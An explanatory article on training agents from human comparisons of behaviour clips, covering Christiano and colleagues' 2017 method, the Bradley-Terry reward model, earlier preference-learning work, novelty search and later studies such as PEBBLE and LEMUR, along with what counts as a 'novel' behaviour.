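# Teaching agents new behaviours from human comparisons instead of hand-written rewards

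## How an agent is trained from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human comparisons teaches a computer-controlled agent, such as a simulated robot or a video-game player, a task for which it has no scoring rule. A person watches pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better clip in each pair. A neural network learns to predict those choices, and the agent trains to do whatever the network scores highly. Researchers tried the idea on small problems from about 2011. The best-known version comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017).

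In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step it receives an observation, such as a screen image or the angles of a robot's joints, and chooses an action using a rule called the policy, which is now usually a neural network. The environment then returns a number, the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. Nobody shows the agent what to do, so it tries varied actions, which researchers call exploration, and the algorithm makes the ones that led to high reward more likely.

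The agent's behaviour therefore depends heavily on the reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. For most other tasks, a programmer has to write a formula, which can be hard even for household tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, two examples given by Christiano and colleagues. The formula has to calculate the reward from the robot's sensor readings, and no sensor measures whether a table is clean or an egg is scrambled. The programmer can write a rough substitute, but the agent will then maximise that substitute even where it differs from the intended task. For instance, a robot rewarded for a camera image of a bare tabletop would get the same reward for sweeping the plates onto the floor as for carrying them to the sink. Anyone watching could tell which was better, and the method relies on that ability.

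### The training loop

The system learns both a policy and a reward network. The reward network takes an observation and an action and outputs a number, which replaces the hand-written reward.

The policy acts first, starting with random weights, so a simulated robot initially moves at random. This starting policy matters because a judge can only prefer behaviours that the agent happens to produce. Some later researchers therefore pre-train the policy to explore before they ask for any comparisons.

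A program then cuts clips of one to two seconds from the recorded behaviour and sends them in pairs to a judge, who in these experiments was either a contractor or one of the researchers. The contractors had a one- or two-sentence description of the task and instructions to pick the clip in which better things happen, based on what they saw and not on how the agent had got into its situation. They took three to five seconds per answer on average. They could also press a key for "tie" or "can't tell". The system records a tie as half a vote for each clip, since the two should score about the same, and discards the pair after a "can't tell". In a task where a pendulum had to stay upright, the researchers told contractors to expect many ties between pendulums that had fallen over and many "can't tells" where the pendulum was off the screen.

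The answers go to the reward network, which trains to predict them. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, meanwhile, trains the policy on the reward network's output, much as it would on a game score. The one oddity is that this score keeps changing as new comparisons arrive. For that reason Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy's weights directly and cope fairly well with a shifting reward. On the robot tasks they also tuned a bonus for randomness in the agent's actions, to keep it exploring. (Developers who train language models this way add a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the starting policy.)

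The judge compares recorded behaviour, the reward network learns from the judge's answers, and the policy learns from the updated reward network, all at the same time. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons used behaviour from the random starting policy. After that, the rate of questions fell steadily, to half its initial level after two million steps. The early comparisons give the policy an initial goal, and the later ones cover situations that only a better policy reaches. A reward network trained only on a robot's random movements has no basis for telling a good run from a bad one. In experiments that gathered all the comparisons at the start, the network captured only part of the true reward, and agents that maximised it sometimes behaved bizarrely.

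The researchers also kept the agent from learning about the goal from other sources. In the standard versions of some robot tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over, which gives even an agent that never sees a reward some information about the goal. The researchers removed these endings, and on the Atari video games they blacked out the part of the screen that displays the score.

### From choices to a reward

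A judge supplies choices and the policy needs numbers. The bridge between them is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference between two scores into the probability that one option wins. Let R(A) be the sum of the reward network's outputs over all the steps of clip A, and R(B) the same sum for clip B. The predicted probability that the judge prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

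Only the difference between the sums matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other.

To fit the network they minimise the cross-entropy loss, a standard penalty for assigning low probability to what actually happened. For one comparison it is

loss = −μ(A) ln P(A over B) − μ(B) ln P(B over A)

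where μ records the judge's answer: 1 for the preferred clip and 0 for the other, or one half each for a tie. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total of these losses over the recorded comparisons.

Suppose the network's outputs add up to 2.0 for clip A and 1.0 for clip B. Since exp 2.0 is 7.389 and exp 1.0 is 2.718, the predicted chance that the judge prefers A is 7.389 / (7.389 + 2.718), or 0.731. If the judge picks A, the loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313. If the judge picks B, the loss is −ln 0.269 = 1.313, about four times as large, and the correction to the weights is also larger. If the judge calls it a tie, the loss is the average of the two, 0.813. Training can lower this to 0.693 by making the two totals equal.

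The loss constrains only each clip's total reward. A clip of a simulated robot contains between 15 and 60 steps, and a single choice does not reveal which steps decided it. Over hundreds of comparisons, though, similar postures and movements appear in many clips, so fewer and fewer ways of dividing the reward among the steps fit all the choices. Using an unweighted sum also assumes that the judge gives a good moment equal weight wherever it falls in the clip.

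Human judges make mistakes at some constant rate, however obvious the pair. As the gap between two clips grows, the predicted probability approaches 1, so a single mistake on an obvious pair can produce a very large loss. With a gap of 10, the wrong answer produces a loss of 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10% of answers are random. In the example, this lowers the prediction only slightly, from 0.731 to 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.708. But no prediction can now exceed 0.95, so a mistake on even the most obvious pair produces a loss of about 3.

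The comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point. If the clips are of equal length, adding the same constant to the reward for every step doesn't change any of the predictions. The network's outputs are therefore rescaled to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before the policy trains on them.

Judges choose between clips instead of scoring each one because the authors found it much easier for people to compare consistently than to score consistently. They also tested both methods with a simulated judge, a program that answers by consulting a reward function hidden from the agent. On the robot tasks, a network trained on the program's choices did much better than one trained on each clip's exact total reward, probably because the totals vary so widely in size that they are hard to fit. On the Atari games, neither version was consistently better, so the reason to use comparisons there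 is that people find them easier.

Clip length is a similar compromise. Judges needed some time to understand even a very short clip, and beyond a certain point judging time grew in proportion to clip length. The network learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. The authors aimed for the shortest length at which judging time had become proportional.

In practice, the reward is the average of the normalised outputs of three networks. Each network trains on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, so their training data overlap but differ. The ensemble also helps to decide which pairs to show the judge. The program draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it will show, has each network predict the judge's choice, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most. Suppose the three networks put the chance of a win for clip A at 0.9, 0.5 and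 0.1 for one pair, and all put it at 0.5 for another. The average is 0.5 for both pairs, but in the first case the comparisons so far have not settled the matter, and either answer will correct at least one network. In the second, the clips may simply be equally good.

Christiano and colleagues call their rule for selecting pairs a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. They would have liked to estimate how much improvement to expect from each answer, but they left that to future work.

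### Demonstrations and step-by-step scores

Agents can also learn without a hand-written reward by imitating people, an older method than learning from comparisons. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) surveys the main forms of imitation. In behavioural cloning, a person performs the task and the policy learns to take the same action in the same situation. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program works out a reward under which the person's actions score best, and the agent then trains on that reward. Both can work very well. One group trained a drone to fly along a forest trail using pictures from cameras worn by a hiker, with each picture labelled with the direction the hiker walked.

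Both forms also need somebody who can do the task. Nobody can demonstrate how a one-legged robot, or one with a dozen joints arranged unlike a human's, should move each joint from moment to moment. A judge only needs to recognise the right behaviour. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a coach improving an athlete whose performance the coach could never match. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag add in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011) that the robot's body can do whatever the judge prefers, because the robot itself produced everything the judge sees, whereas a human may demonstrate something the robot's body cannot do.

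An agent takes longer to learn without a demonstration, because a demonstration starts it close to good behaviour. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) measured this delay on two small simulated problems: choosing drug doses for a cancer patient and driving an underpowered car out of a valley ("mountain car"). Inverse reinforcement learning, which started from an expert's run, found the best policy after two rounds on the first problem and about seven on the second. The method based on comparisons caught up after about 15 rounds on each. This delay is modest, and it is a disadvantage only when a demonstration is available, because inverse reinforcement learning needs one.

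The other alternative is to have a person score the agent's actions as they happen. In one early system, a trainer pressed buttons to give the agent a reward of +0.5 or −0.5, and silence counted as zero. The trainer needs no special skill, but the method takes far too much of the trainer's time if the agent learns only while somebody is watching. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a plain-language account of the Christiano experiments, a simulated robot needed about 70 hours of experience to learn a backflip, but the judge spent less than an hour on some 900 comparisons. Each comparison showed two clips of a second and a half, so the judge saw about 45 minutes of footage, or roughly 1% of the robot's experience. The Atari agents played for 50 million steps, which is more than 900 hours of play at the speed the judges saw the clips. The 5,500 comparisons cover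 about five of those hours, and the learned reward supplies the scores for the rest.

By 2017, human time was no longer the obvious bottleneck. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one Atari run cost about $25.

The contrast with step-by-step scoring is less sharp than those figures suggest. TAMER, a method from 2009, also fits a model to the trainer's scores, so the trainer doesn't have to score every action. Zhang and colleagues describe a later version that learned an Atari bowling game well enough to beat its own trainers. They also point out that comparisons, though less frequent than scores, may each take more time and thought, since the judge has to watch two stretches of behaviour. The human effort required is a decisive objection to systems that feed human scores straight to the agent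 as its reward. For methods like TAMER, the difference in effort is mostly one of degree, and the stronger objection in 2017 was that nobody had yet shown them working on tasks of comparable difficulty.

### Preference methods before 2017

The basic loop was some years old by then. The 2011 work of Akrour and colleagues came from swarm robotics, where an engineer wants many small robots to achieve something together but often doesn't know what any single robot should do. The engineer then can't write a reward for the individual robot or demonstrate its behaviour. In their method, a robot performed a complete run, an expert ranked the run against earlier ones, and a program fitted a score to the rankings and used that score to find the next policy to try. They tested this on a robot that had to reach a target in a maze and on a pair of robots that had to move in synchrony.

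The 2012 version added a rule for choosing which run to show next, to reduce the number of rankings needed. A program ranked the runs. On the mountain car problem, it ranked first the run that reached the hilltop soonest, and in the cancer simulation, the run with the lowest sum of tumour size and drug toxicity after twelve months.

In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) tested their system on a simulated bicycle, which it learned to keep upright after about 15 comparisons, and on a small humanoid robot, which learned to reach a target pose after 10 to 24. They also modelled the judge's mistakes. In a grid-world test with a simulated judge, a system that underestimated the judge's competence was overcautious and learned slowly. It kept presenting poor runs that were hard to tell apart, so the judge made more errors.

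Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, replaced complete runs with short clips, which they argued are easier for people to judge. Both clips in a pair started from the same state, which requires a simulator that can place the agent in any chosen state. The clips used in 2017 generally began in different states, which made them harder to compare. No person took part in these 2012 experiments either. A program favoured whichever clip looked more like a target policy that the researchers had designed by hand. They tested four textbook control problems and found, as Christiano and colleagues would later, that careful selection of pairs helps on some tasks and hardly at all on others. On mountain car, 50 selected comparisons were as effective as more than 500 random ones, while on the bicycle task the gain was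 hard to see.

The main restriction in the Akrour experiments was that the score had to be a simple weighted sum, which allows a program to learn from a dozen or two answers but leaves little room for complicated goals. In 2011 and 2012, the features were clusters that a program had found in the robot's own sensor and motor readings, and the score was a weighted sum of the time spent in each. A 2014 pole-balancing task used nine preset features. Christiano and colleagues describe the rewards as built from hand-coded features, which fits the 2014 task better than the earlier work. They also describe the experiments as limited to small discrete problems and to continuous ones with four degrees of freedom, which is fair because the bicycle, the largest of the continuous problems, has four state variables.

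The 2017 system dropped that restriction. It used a neural network to represent the reward, and it handled simulated bodies with dozens of degrees of freedom and Atari games from raw pixels. It needed about a hundred times as many comparisons as the Akrour experiments but less than ten times as much human time, because each comparison covered a second or two of behaviour instead of a complete run. It also used human judges. In both groups' 2012 experiments, a program had made the comparisons, using a criterion or target policy that the researchers had already written, so the agents learned only what the researchers could have specified in code.

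## What can be meant by a new behaviour

A behaviour that a researcher could have specified in code may still be new in other senses. For example, the agent may never have done it before, or nobody may have demonstrated it to the agent. Papers on learning from comparisons often call their results "novel" without distinguishing these senses. The word is used in at least five, and each needs its own test.

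1. Unrewarded: the benchmark (the standard set of tasks that researchers share) supplies no reward for the behaviour. Reading the benchmark's code settles this.
2. Hard to code: a competent programmer could not readily write a reward for it. To test this, give a programmer the simulator's variables and a fixed amount of time, train an agent on whatever formula results, and ask people whether the agent does what they wanted.
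3. Undemonstrated: nobody showed the agent the behaviour or, in a stronger version, nobody could have. The training data settle the weaker version. For the stronger one, hand a person the controls and let them practise.
4. Absent at the start: the starting policy never or almost never produced it. Run that policy many times before training begins, and count.
5. Unforeseen: the trainer did not have it in mind. Ask the trainer to write down the goal before training, and compare the result with the note.

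A behaviour can pass one of these tests and fail another. The Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has a benchmark task that rewards it for moving to the right. No benchmark reward covers running to the left, but a programmer could write one by changing a sign. By contrast, Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in a 2016 match, was certainly unforeseen. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a move "no human would have recommended". Yet Go has a clear winner, so a programmer can write a reward for winning in one line.

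### How the papers use the word

Christiano and colleagues describe their novel behaviours as examples of tasks "for which no reward function is available". They taught the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips, the Half-Cheetah to move forward on one leg, and a car in the Atari racing game Enduro to keep level with the traffic. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), which presents a later and more efficient version of the method, uses "novel" for behaviours "not defined in original benchmarks". Its examples are a cart that swings a pole, a four-legged robot that waves a front leg, and another Hopper backflip.

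Both papers also make the stronger claim that the rewards would be hard to write. Christiano and colleagues call it "unclear" how anyone would do so, and Lee and colleagues mention behaviours for which a typical reward is difficult to engineer. Neither paper describes a programmer trying and failing to write one, and people did later write a reward for the backflip. So the papers establish that the behaviours were unrewarded, but the claim that they were hard to code rests on the researchers' impression.

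Leike and colleagues argue that a suitable reward exists whenever the wanted behaviour is possible. Take the set of all histories of observations and actions in which the agent behaves as the user wants. If the set isn't empty, there is a function that rewards the agent only while its history belongs to the set, and an agent that maximises this function will behave as wanted. The practical difficulty is writing the function down. How hard that is depends on the programmer, the time allowed and the variables available. In a simulator, a program can read a robot's exact height and tilt, but with a real robot and a camera it would first have to work them out from pixels.

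### Goals in words and goals in code

For tasks without a reward, Christiano and colleagues began with "a goal expressed in natural language" and asked the judge to choose clips by how well they met it. The researchers had specified each behaviour before training, in words though not in code, so the agent cannot be credited with coming up with the backflip.

Some of the wording was close to code. For the Enduro task, the judge's instructions were to avoid both passing other cars and being passed, though an empty road was fine too. Programmers handle special cases like the empty road in much the same way. In the standard Hopper task, which has a benchmark reward, the instructions defined the robot's centre as the joint nearest its pointed end, put that joint's movement to the right first, and used its height as the tiebreaker. A programmer could translate this almost line by line. "Do a backflip"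 is much further from code because it doesn't mention a joint or a quantity to measure.

The words also left the detailed movement open. Nobody had to decide how far the robot should crouch, when it should push off or how fast it should turn. The learning algorithm found joint commands that worked, and the judge only had to look at the result. A judge may also discover preferences while comparing. They might choose between two successful flips by picking the steadier landing, although the original goal didn't mention landings. Comparisons can then add details to the goal that the trainer had not put into words, whereas someone writing a reward formula has to think of them first.

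The three behaviours of 2017 were new in the sense that their benchmarks didn't reward them and nobody demonstrated them to the agent. A person could probably have demonstrated the driving, because Enduro was made for human players, but could hardly have demonstrated the two robots' movements. The starting policies were random, so they are very unlikely to have done a series of backflips or kept pace with traffic for long, though a random driver might well be level with another car for an instant. Christiano and colleagues don't report how often either happened.

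In all three cases, the action the agent would learn was foreseen. The joint movements were not, but they rarely are in reinforcement learning. An agent with a hand-written reward for running to the right also has to find its own gait. Unforeseen movements are therefore not evidence that comparisons teach something a hand-written reward could not.

Lee and colleagues offer evidence for the same conclusion. They trained the same robot to wave different legs and to spin in opposite directions, and took this as a sign that the trainer could steer the agent in a controlled way. The result is good for anyone who wants a particular behaviour, but it also shows that the trainer had chosen the behaviour beforehand.

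### New to the agent and new in history

In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Margaret Boden (2009) distinguishes two kinds of novelty in the ideas of people and programs. An idea is psychologically novel if it is new to whoever produced it, even if others had it before, and historically novel if no one has had it before. For an agent, the nearest equivalent of psychological novelty is a behaviour absent from the starting policy.

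An absence is harder to establish than it looks. If a behaviour fails to appear in 1,000 independent runs, one can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 0.3%, or three in a thousand. The distinction between never and almost never also affects what training has to do. If the starting policy already does a backflip once in a thousand runs, training can simply make it more frequent. If it never does one, training has to build the behaviour from partial successes, such as a hop that tips slightly backwards. (For language models, whose starting policy comes from human text, it is a live question how much training on comparisons adds and how much it selects.)

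Whether a behaviour is new also depends on the starting policy. Christiano and colleagues began with random network weights. Lee and colleagues first trained their agent to explore for 10,000 steps without any comparisons, because random behaviour is repetitive and hard to judge. The same behaviour could be new relative to the random policy but already present after exploration.

If a behaviour is new only when nobody has done it before, a backflip is not new, since gymnasts have long done them. It may be the first by a particular simulated body, but any behaviour is a first if described narrowly enough.

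Credit is a separate question. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. She deserves credit for imagination even though Shakespeare said it first, but less if an adult had mentioned some of the key ideas while discussing the subject with her. A judge who answers comparisons with a backflip in mind is in much the same position as that adult, because the agent's first backflip is new to the agent but the idea came from the judge.

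Boden requires creative ideas to be valuable as well as new. Without that condition, a robot with random weights would count as highly creative, since it rarely repeats a sequence of movements exactly. In learning from comparisons, the agent generates varied behaviours through exploration, and the judge's choices determine which of them count as valuable.

The judge need not have a goal in mind, however. Boden describes programs that randomly change their own image-making rules. A person picks the most pleasing images, and the program breeds the next generation from them. The results sometimes astonish the person choosing, who can't see how an image relates to its parent. Boden adds that the hard part of automating the selection is stating our aesthetic values clearly, the same difficulty that leads researchers to use comparisons instead of a formula. A judge could train a robot this way,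 choosing whatever looked interesting, and might well end up with something unforeseen, but the demonstrations of 2017 and 2021 did not do this.

### Novelty as distance

Evolutionary computing offers a way to measure newness. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The usual method keeps the networks whose robots finish nearest the goal. In a maze with dead ends near the goal, this favours robots that get stuck there. Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal during selection and favours robots whose behaviour differs most from that of earlier robots.

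The novelty of a behaviour x is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours on record:

novelty(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, n₁) + … + dist(x, nₖ)]

Here n₁ to nₖ are those nearest neighbours. For the maze, Lehman and Stanley described each behaviour by the robot's final position alone, and compared behaviours by the squared straight-line distance between those positions.

Suppose that three earlier robots finished at (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 3), and that k is 2. Robot A finishes at (2, 2). Its squared distances from the three are 2, 1 and 2, so its novelty, the mean of the two smallest, is (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. Robot B finishes at (6, 5), with squared distances of 41, 32 and 29, so its novelty is (29 + 32)/2 = 30.5. The program is therefore much more likely to breed from B. Suppose that A then joins the record, and that robot C also finishes at (2, 2), but only after touring the whole maze,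 which no earlier robot has done. C still scores only 0.5, because its squared distance is 0 from A and 1 from the robot at (2, 1).

The formula can measure only differences that the description of behaviour includes. If a researcher described the Hopper by its final position, a backflip on the spot would count as the same behaviour as standing still. A fuller description sometimes helps. Lehman and Stanley also recorded the maze robot's position up to 200 times per run, which separates different routes, and the search did about as well as before. But with too much detail, two clumsy versions of one flip can differ as much as a flip and a hop. Someone has to decide which differences matter, much as a programmer does when writing a reward.

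Distance also takes no account of value. In a walking task, novelty search initially rewards a two-legged robot for finding new ways to fall over. This can be useful, because once the robot has used up the easy ways of falling, it has to stay up longer to do anything new. In the harder of two enclosed mazes, novelty search found the way through in 39 of 40 runs, against 3 of 40 for selection by distance to the goal. After Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, it succeeded in only 5 runs of 100. A robot could now score well by wandering off into a fresh patch of empty space, without learning anything about the maze. (Selection by distance to the goal managed 2 of 100, so the open maze was hard for both.)

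The exploration phase in PEBBLE uses a closely related measure. At each step the agent receives a reward equal to the logarithm of the distance between its current state and the k-th nearest state in its recorded experience. The measure scores individual states, so a new sequence of familiar states receives little reward. PEBBLE uses it to give the judge a more varied set of clips. The judge's comparisons then give the agent a goal, which novelty search lacks. PEBBLE rescores the experience recorded during exploration with the reward learned from those comparisons and continues training the agent on it.

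### Recognising what one cannot produce

An agent can be taught a behaviour that nobody can demonstrate only if a judge can recognise it. Leike and colleagues assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the behaviour that leads to it. They support this with an analogy from the theory of computation, the problem of finding a round trip on a road map that visits every town exactly once. With known methods, finding such a trip can take time that grows exponentially with the number of towns, but anyone can check a proposed trip by following it. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for this class of problems. If they are right, finding a trip really is harder than checking one. The analogy somewhat overstates the reliability of human judges, because following a trip gives a certain answer, while someone judging a second or two of video can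 be wrong.

Leike and colleagues also name exceptions. Checking the answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as answering it, though asking for an explanation as well usually makes checking easier than answering. They say people need help to judge some other results, such as machine code, folded proteins and the delayed effects of a new gene in an ecosystem. For these, they propose using the same method to train agents that assist the judge. They leave open whether the assistants' mistakes would build up from one stage to the next.

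A more serious objection is that judges apply standards they already have, so they are likely to miss the merit of the most original behaviour. If no human would have recommended move 37, a judge comparing it with a conventional move would probably have chosen the conventional one, and the agent would have learned to avoid move 37. Ignaz Semmelweis's contemporaries reviled him for telling doctors that washing their hands would prevent puerperal fever. Boden observes that people may need years to become adept at recognising radically new ideas, whereas the contractors who compared behaviours in 2017 answered within seconds.

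Leike and colleagues partly answer this objection by saying that the user should judge outcomes and leave the agent to work out which actions produced them. A judge who saw the whole game would have credited the winner's moves, including Move 37. But the judge has to see the outcome, and a short clip often ends too early to show it. The objection is therefore weak for a backflip, where the take-off, turn and landing are all visible within a second or two, but strong for any behaviour whose merit appears later or can't be seen.

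This limit affected even simple simulated tasks. The benchmark rewards for the robots penalised large joint forces, and Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty because a judge can't see forces in a video. They told their Atari judges to play each game for five minutes first, since it is often hard to tell from short clips what a game is about. In the puzzle game Q*bert, the agent trained by human judges never learned to beat the first level, and the researchers suspected that the clips were too confusing to judge.

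## Behaviours taught by human judges in simulation

The behaviours Christiano and colleagues chose to demonstrate suited short clips much better than Q*bert did, because a judge can recognise each behaviour at a glance.

### The demonstrations of 2017

The Hopper learned to flip backwards, land upright and flip again. The judge made about 900 comparisons in less than an hour, while the robot practised for 70 hours of simulated time.

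The judge never saw a long series of flips, because a clip of one and a half seconds has room for about one. The robot probably learned to repeat them because the training algorithm maximised total reward over a much longer period than a clip. It discounted later rewards by 0.5% per step, so a reward 200 steps ahead still counted for 37% of its value, while a clip lasted 60 steps at most. A robot that lands on its foot can earn the reward for another flip, but one that lands on its head has to get up first. A judge who only ever favoured single flips could therefore still end up with a robot that lands well and keeps flipping.

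The Half-Cheetah learned to move forward while standing on one leg from 800 comparisons in under an hour. The two parts of this goal can conflict early in training. One clip may show the robot running well on both legs, while the other shows it balancing on one leg without moving forward. Christiano and colleagues don't say how they chose between such clips.

In Enduro, the agent learned from roughly 1,300 comparisons to keep level with other cars. At the contractors' usual pace, that is 65 to 110 minutes of judging. The agent trained on 4 million frames of play, less than a tenth of what the same paper's agents had on the benchmark Atari tasks. OpenAI's summary describes the agent as keeping "precisely" even with the traffic. But according to the paper, it stayed almost exactly level with moving cars for a substantial fraction of the episode, and changes in the background confused it.

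The scenery in Enduro changes with the weather and the time of day, and both the policy and the reward network take images of only 84 by 84 pixels as input. The agent may have failed because the policy didn't recognise cars against snow, or because the reward network gave meaningless scores to scenes that rarely appeared in the comparisons. The paper doesn't identify the cause, but the agent had clearly learned something narrower than "stay level with the traffic".

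The researchers judged all three behaviours themselves, and their evidence is a set of videos. They report no scores, repeated runs or ratings by anyone else. They write "consistently" and "a substantial fraction" instead of giving counts, and they don't mention whether they tried other behaviours and gave up on them.

A program could fairly easily have read the Hopper's angle from the simulator and counted the full backward turns that ended upright in ten minutes. This count would work well as a check on a finished agent, but it might make a poor reward for training, because a robot that moves at random would score zero nearly all the time and learn nothing from it.

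A single video is enough to show that the method can produce a backflip, but not how often training succeeds or whether a different judge would get the same result. Christiano and colleagues kept the settings from their benchmark experiments without retuning them for each behaviour, which counts in the method's favour.

### What the contractors taught

The same paper reports better-controlled results on existing tasks. Christiano and colleagues hid the rewards of eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games from the agent, trained it on human comparisons, and used the hidden rewards to measure its performance. Contractors who knew neither the environments nor the algorithm judged all the games and six of the robot tasks. An author judged the other two, Half-Cheetah running and an arm that reaches for a dot, because time was short.

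On the robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were typically only slightly less effective than 700 from a simulated judge. At worst, a human comparison was about half as useful as a simulated one. On the Ant, a four-legged robot, people did clearly better than the simulated judge, apparently because they were told to prioritise the robot standing upright.

On most of the games, 5,500 human comparisons did about as well as 5,500 simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the human comparisons may have fallen short because contractors made mistakes, different contractors on the same run disagreed, or contractors worked at uneven rates, so that too many comparisons came from a few stages of training. The Hopper's score rose irregularly after one contractor departed from the labelling schedule.

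Each curve for the human judges shows a single run, while the curves for the simulated judge average five runs on the robot tasks and three on the games. The human curves therefore don't show how much the outcome varies from one group of contractors to another.

Contractors trained agents towards goals that somebody else had described in a sentence or two, and the researchers used their own comparisons to teach behaviours for which the benchmark has no reward. The paper doesn't report an outsider teaching an unrewarded behaviour, which is what a user of the method would want to do. The closest case is Enduro, where the instructions for contractors include an "even mode" with a rule against passing or being passed. This suggests that contractors judged the task at some stage or that the researchers planned to ask them to. But according to the paper, the researchers made the comparisons behind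 the demonstration themselves.

### Fewer comparisons and more variants

Four years later, Lee and colleagues taught their behaviours with far fewer comparisons. The cart's pole swing and the Hopper's backflip took 50 each, and the four-legged robot's wave took 200. The authors were again the judges, watching one-second clips and spending at most an hour on any experiment. At the pace of the 2017 contractors, 50 comparisons would take about three or four minutes.

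The Hopper learned to backflip from 50 comparisons, one-eighteenth of the 900 used in 2017. PEBBLE's pre-training and its reuse of old experience probably explain much of the difference, since both also reduced the number of comparisons needed in tests with a simulated judge. But the two counts are not directly comparable, because the clips differed in length and the studies shared no standard for a successful flip. Christiano and colleagues describe a robot that lands upright and repeats the movement, whereas Lee and colleagues report only that theirs performs a backflip.

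Fifty answers can teach a behaviour this complicated because they only need to indicate which kinds of movement should score higher, such as turning backwards while off the ground. Each answer is a choice between two clips, so together they carry about 50 bits of information. That is far too little to specify every joint's movements, which the learning algorithm works out.

If so little information from the judge is enough, perhaps the robot was likely to do something similar anyway. An agent trained to explore will kick its legs about, and a light one-legged robot may tumble often. A video of one success can't show how much of the behaviour the judge taught and how much the robot's body and the algorithm tend to produce on their own.

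The variants that Lee and colleagues taught, waving other legs and spinning the opposite way, provide a partial answer. Suppose training always ended with the four-legged robot waving one leg, picked by chance. That leg would be the one the judge wanted a quarter of the time, so a single success would be weak evidence. Two separate trainings would both match the judge's choice only once in 16 times, and four trainings, one for each leg, would all match only once in 256. The body, the algorithm and the exploration phase stay the same throughout, so if the behaviour changes whenever the judge's aim does, the comparisons are the most likely cause.

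Mirror-image variants are particularly useful for showing that the judge's comparisons determine what a robot learns. Spinning clockwise is as difficult as spinning anticlockwise for a symmetrical body, so if a robot learns both, the direction must come from the judge and not from one spin being easier.

Lee and colleagues do not report how many variants they tried or how many failed, and they present these results as videos too. In a stricter test, the judge would draw a target behaviour at random from a list and tell no one, and outsiders would try to name it after watching the trained robot.

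The 2017 experiments contain a looser version of the same test, although Christiano and colleagues don't present it that way. One author gave 700 comparisons to teach the Half-Cheetah to run as fast as possible, and the authors gave 800 to teach it to move on one leg. The robot, the settings and the kind of judge were the same, but the goal was different. In Enduro, agents learned both to pass other cars and to stay beside them. The judges and the number of comparisons also differed, but an agent with a natural tendency to overtake would be unlikely to learn to stay level by accident.

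### Two judges who disagree

In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) focused on the contrast between judges, training a Half-Cheetah for two people at once. One was to prefer fast forward movement, and the other calm movement with little effort. Each gave 200 comparisons in less than 30 minutes.

The system fits a separate reward network to each judge's answers, so the two sets of choices never mix. It then trains six policies, each of which maximises a different weighted sum:

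reward = w × (reward learned from judge A) + (1 − w) × (reward learned from judge B)

A policy with w near 1 mostly follows the preferences of the judge who wants speed, and one with w near 0 those of the judge who wants calm. People can then pick the compromise they like best. If one network were trained on all the answers instead, the judges' preferences would partly cancel out. When one clip showed a faster robot and the other a calmer one, each clip would get one vote, and the network would learn to rate them about equally.

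The judges worked in eight sessions of 25 comparisons. In each session, both judges saw the same pairs, and judge A answered every question before judge B began. The policies then trained for 60,000 steps. For comparison, the researchers also trained one ordinary agent on each judge's answers alone.

The agent trained for speed moved in long, bounding strides. The one trained for calm stayed in a low crouch and covered less ground. Adikari and colleagues judge that a policy trained on both sets of answers balanced the two. This is a cleaner test of control than the leg-waving because the judges answered the same questions about the same clips, so the clips can't explain the difference between the two single-judge agents. The result is still qualitative. A picture of the robots' paths on a common scale shows how far each one travelled, but the human part of the work has no measurements or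 repeated runs.

The experiment is a weaker test of new behaviour than the earlier ones. The benchmark already rewards forward speed and penalises effort, so a programmer could have produced either gait, or a compromise between them, by changing two weights.

The clips also came only from the exploration phase, before the agent had learned anything from the judges, so neither judge compared the bounding gait with the crouching one, or either gait with anything better. This may matter little when the goal is more speed or less movement, because a network can learn from clumsy examples that faster or stiller is better, and the agent can keep improving in that direction. It could matter a lot for a backflip if exploration never produced anything close to one.

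### Authors as judges

Two of the paper's authors served as the judges in *LEMUR*. Adikari and colleagues say this follows earlier work with human feedback, citing Christiano and colleagues. In that 2017 work, authors judged the backflip and the other unrewarded behaviours, but contractors judged most of the benchmark tasks. Adikari and colleagues acknowledge that, because their judges knew the task and the method, the experiment shows only that training on real human answers is feasible. They call for a larger study with independent participants.

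An author has several advantages over a stranger as a judge. Authors know that the network learns from consistent answers, so they are likely to choose a rule early and stick to it. They also know that the robot can improve only gradually, so they will favour partial successes. A stranger told only to look for backflips might answer "can't tell" to every early pair, which would teach the robot nothing. An author may also have watched the robot in earlier experiments and have a good idea of what it can learn, which helps in choosing a goal.

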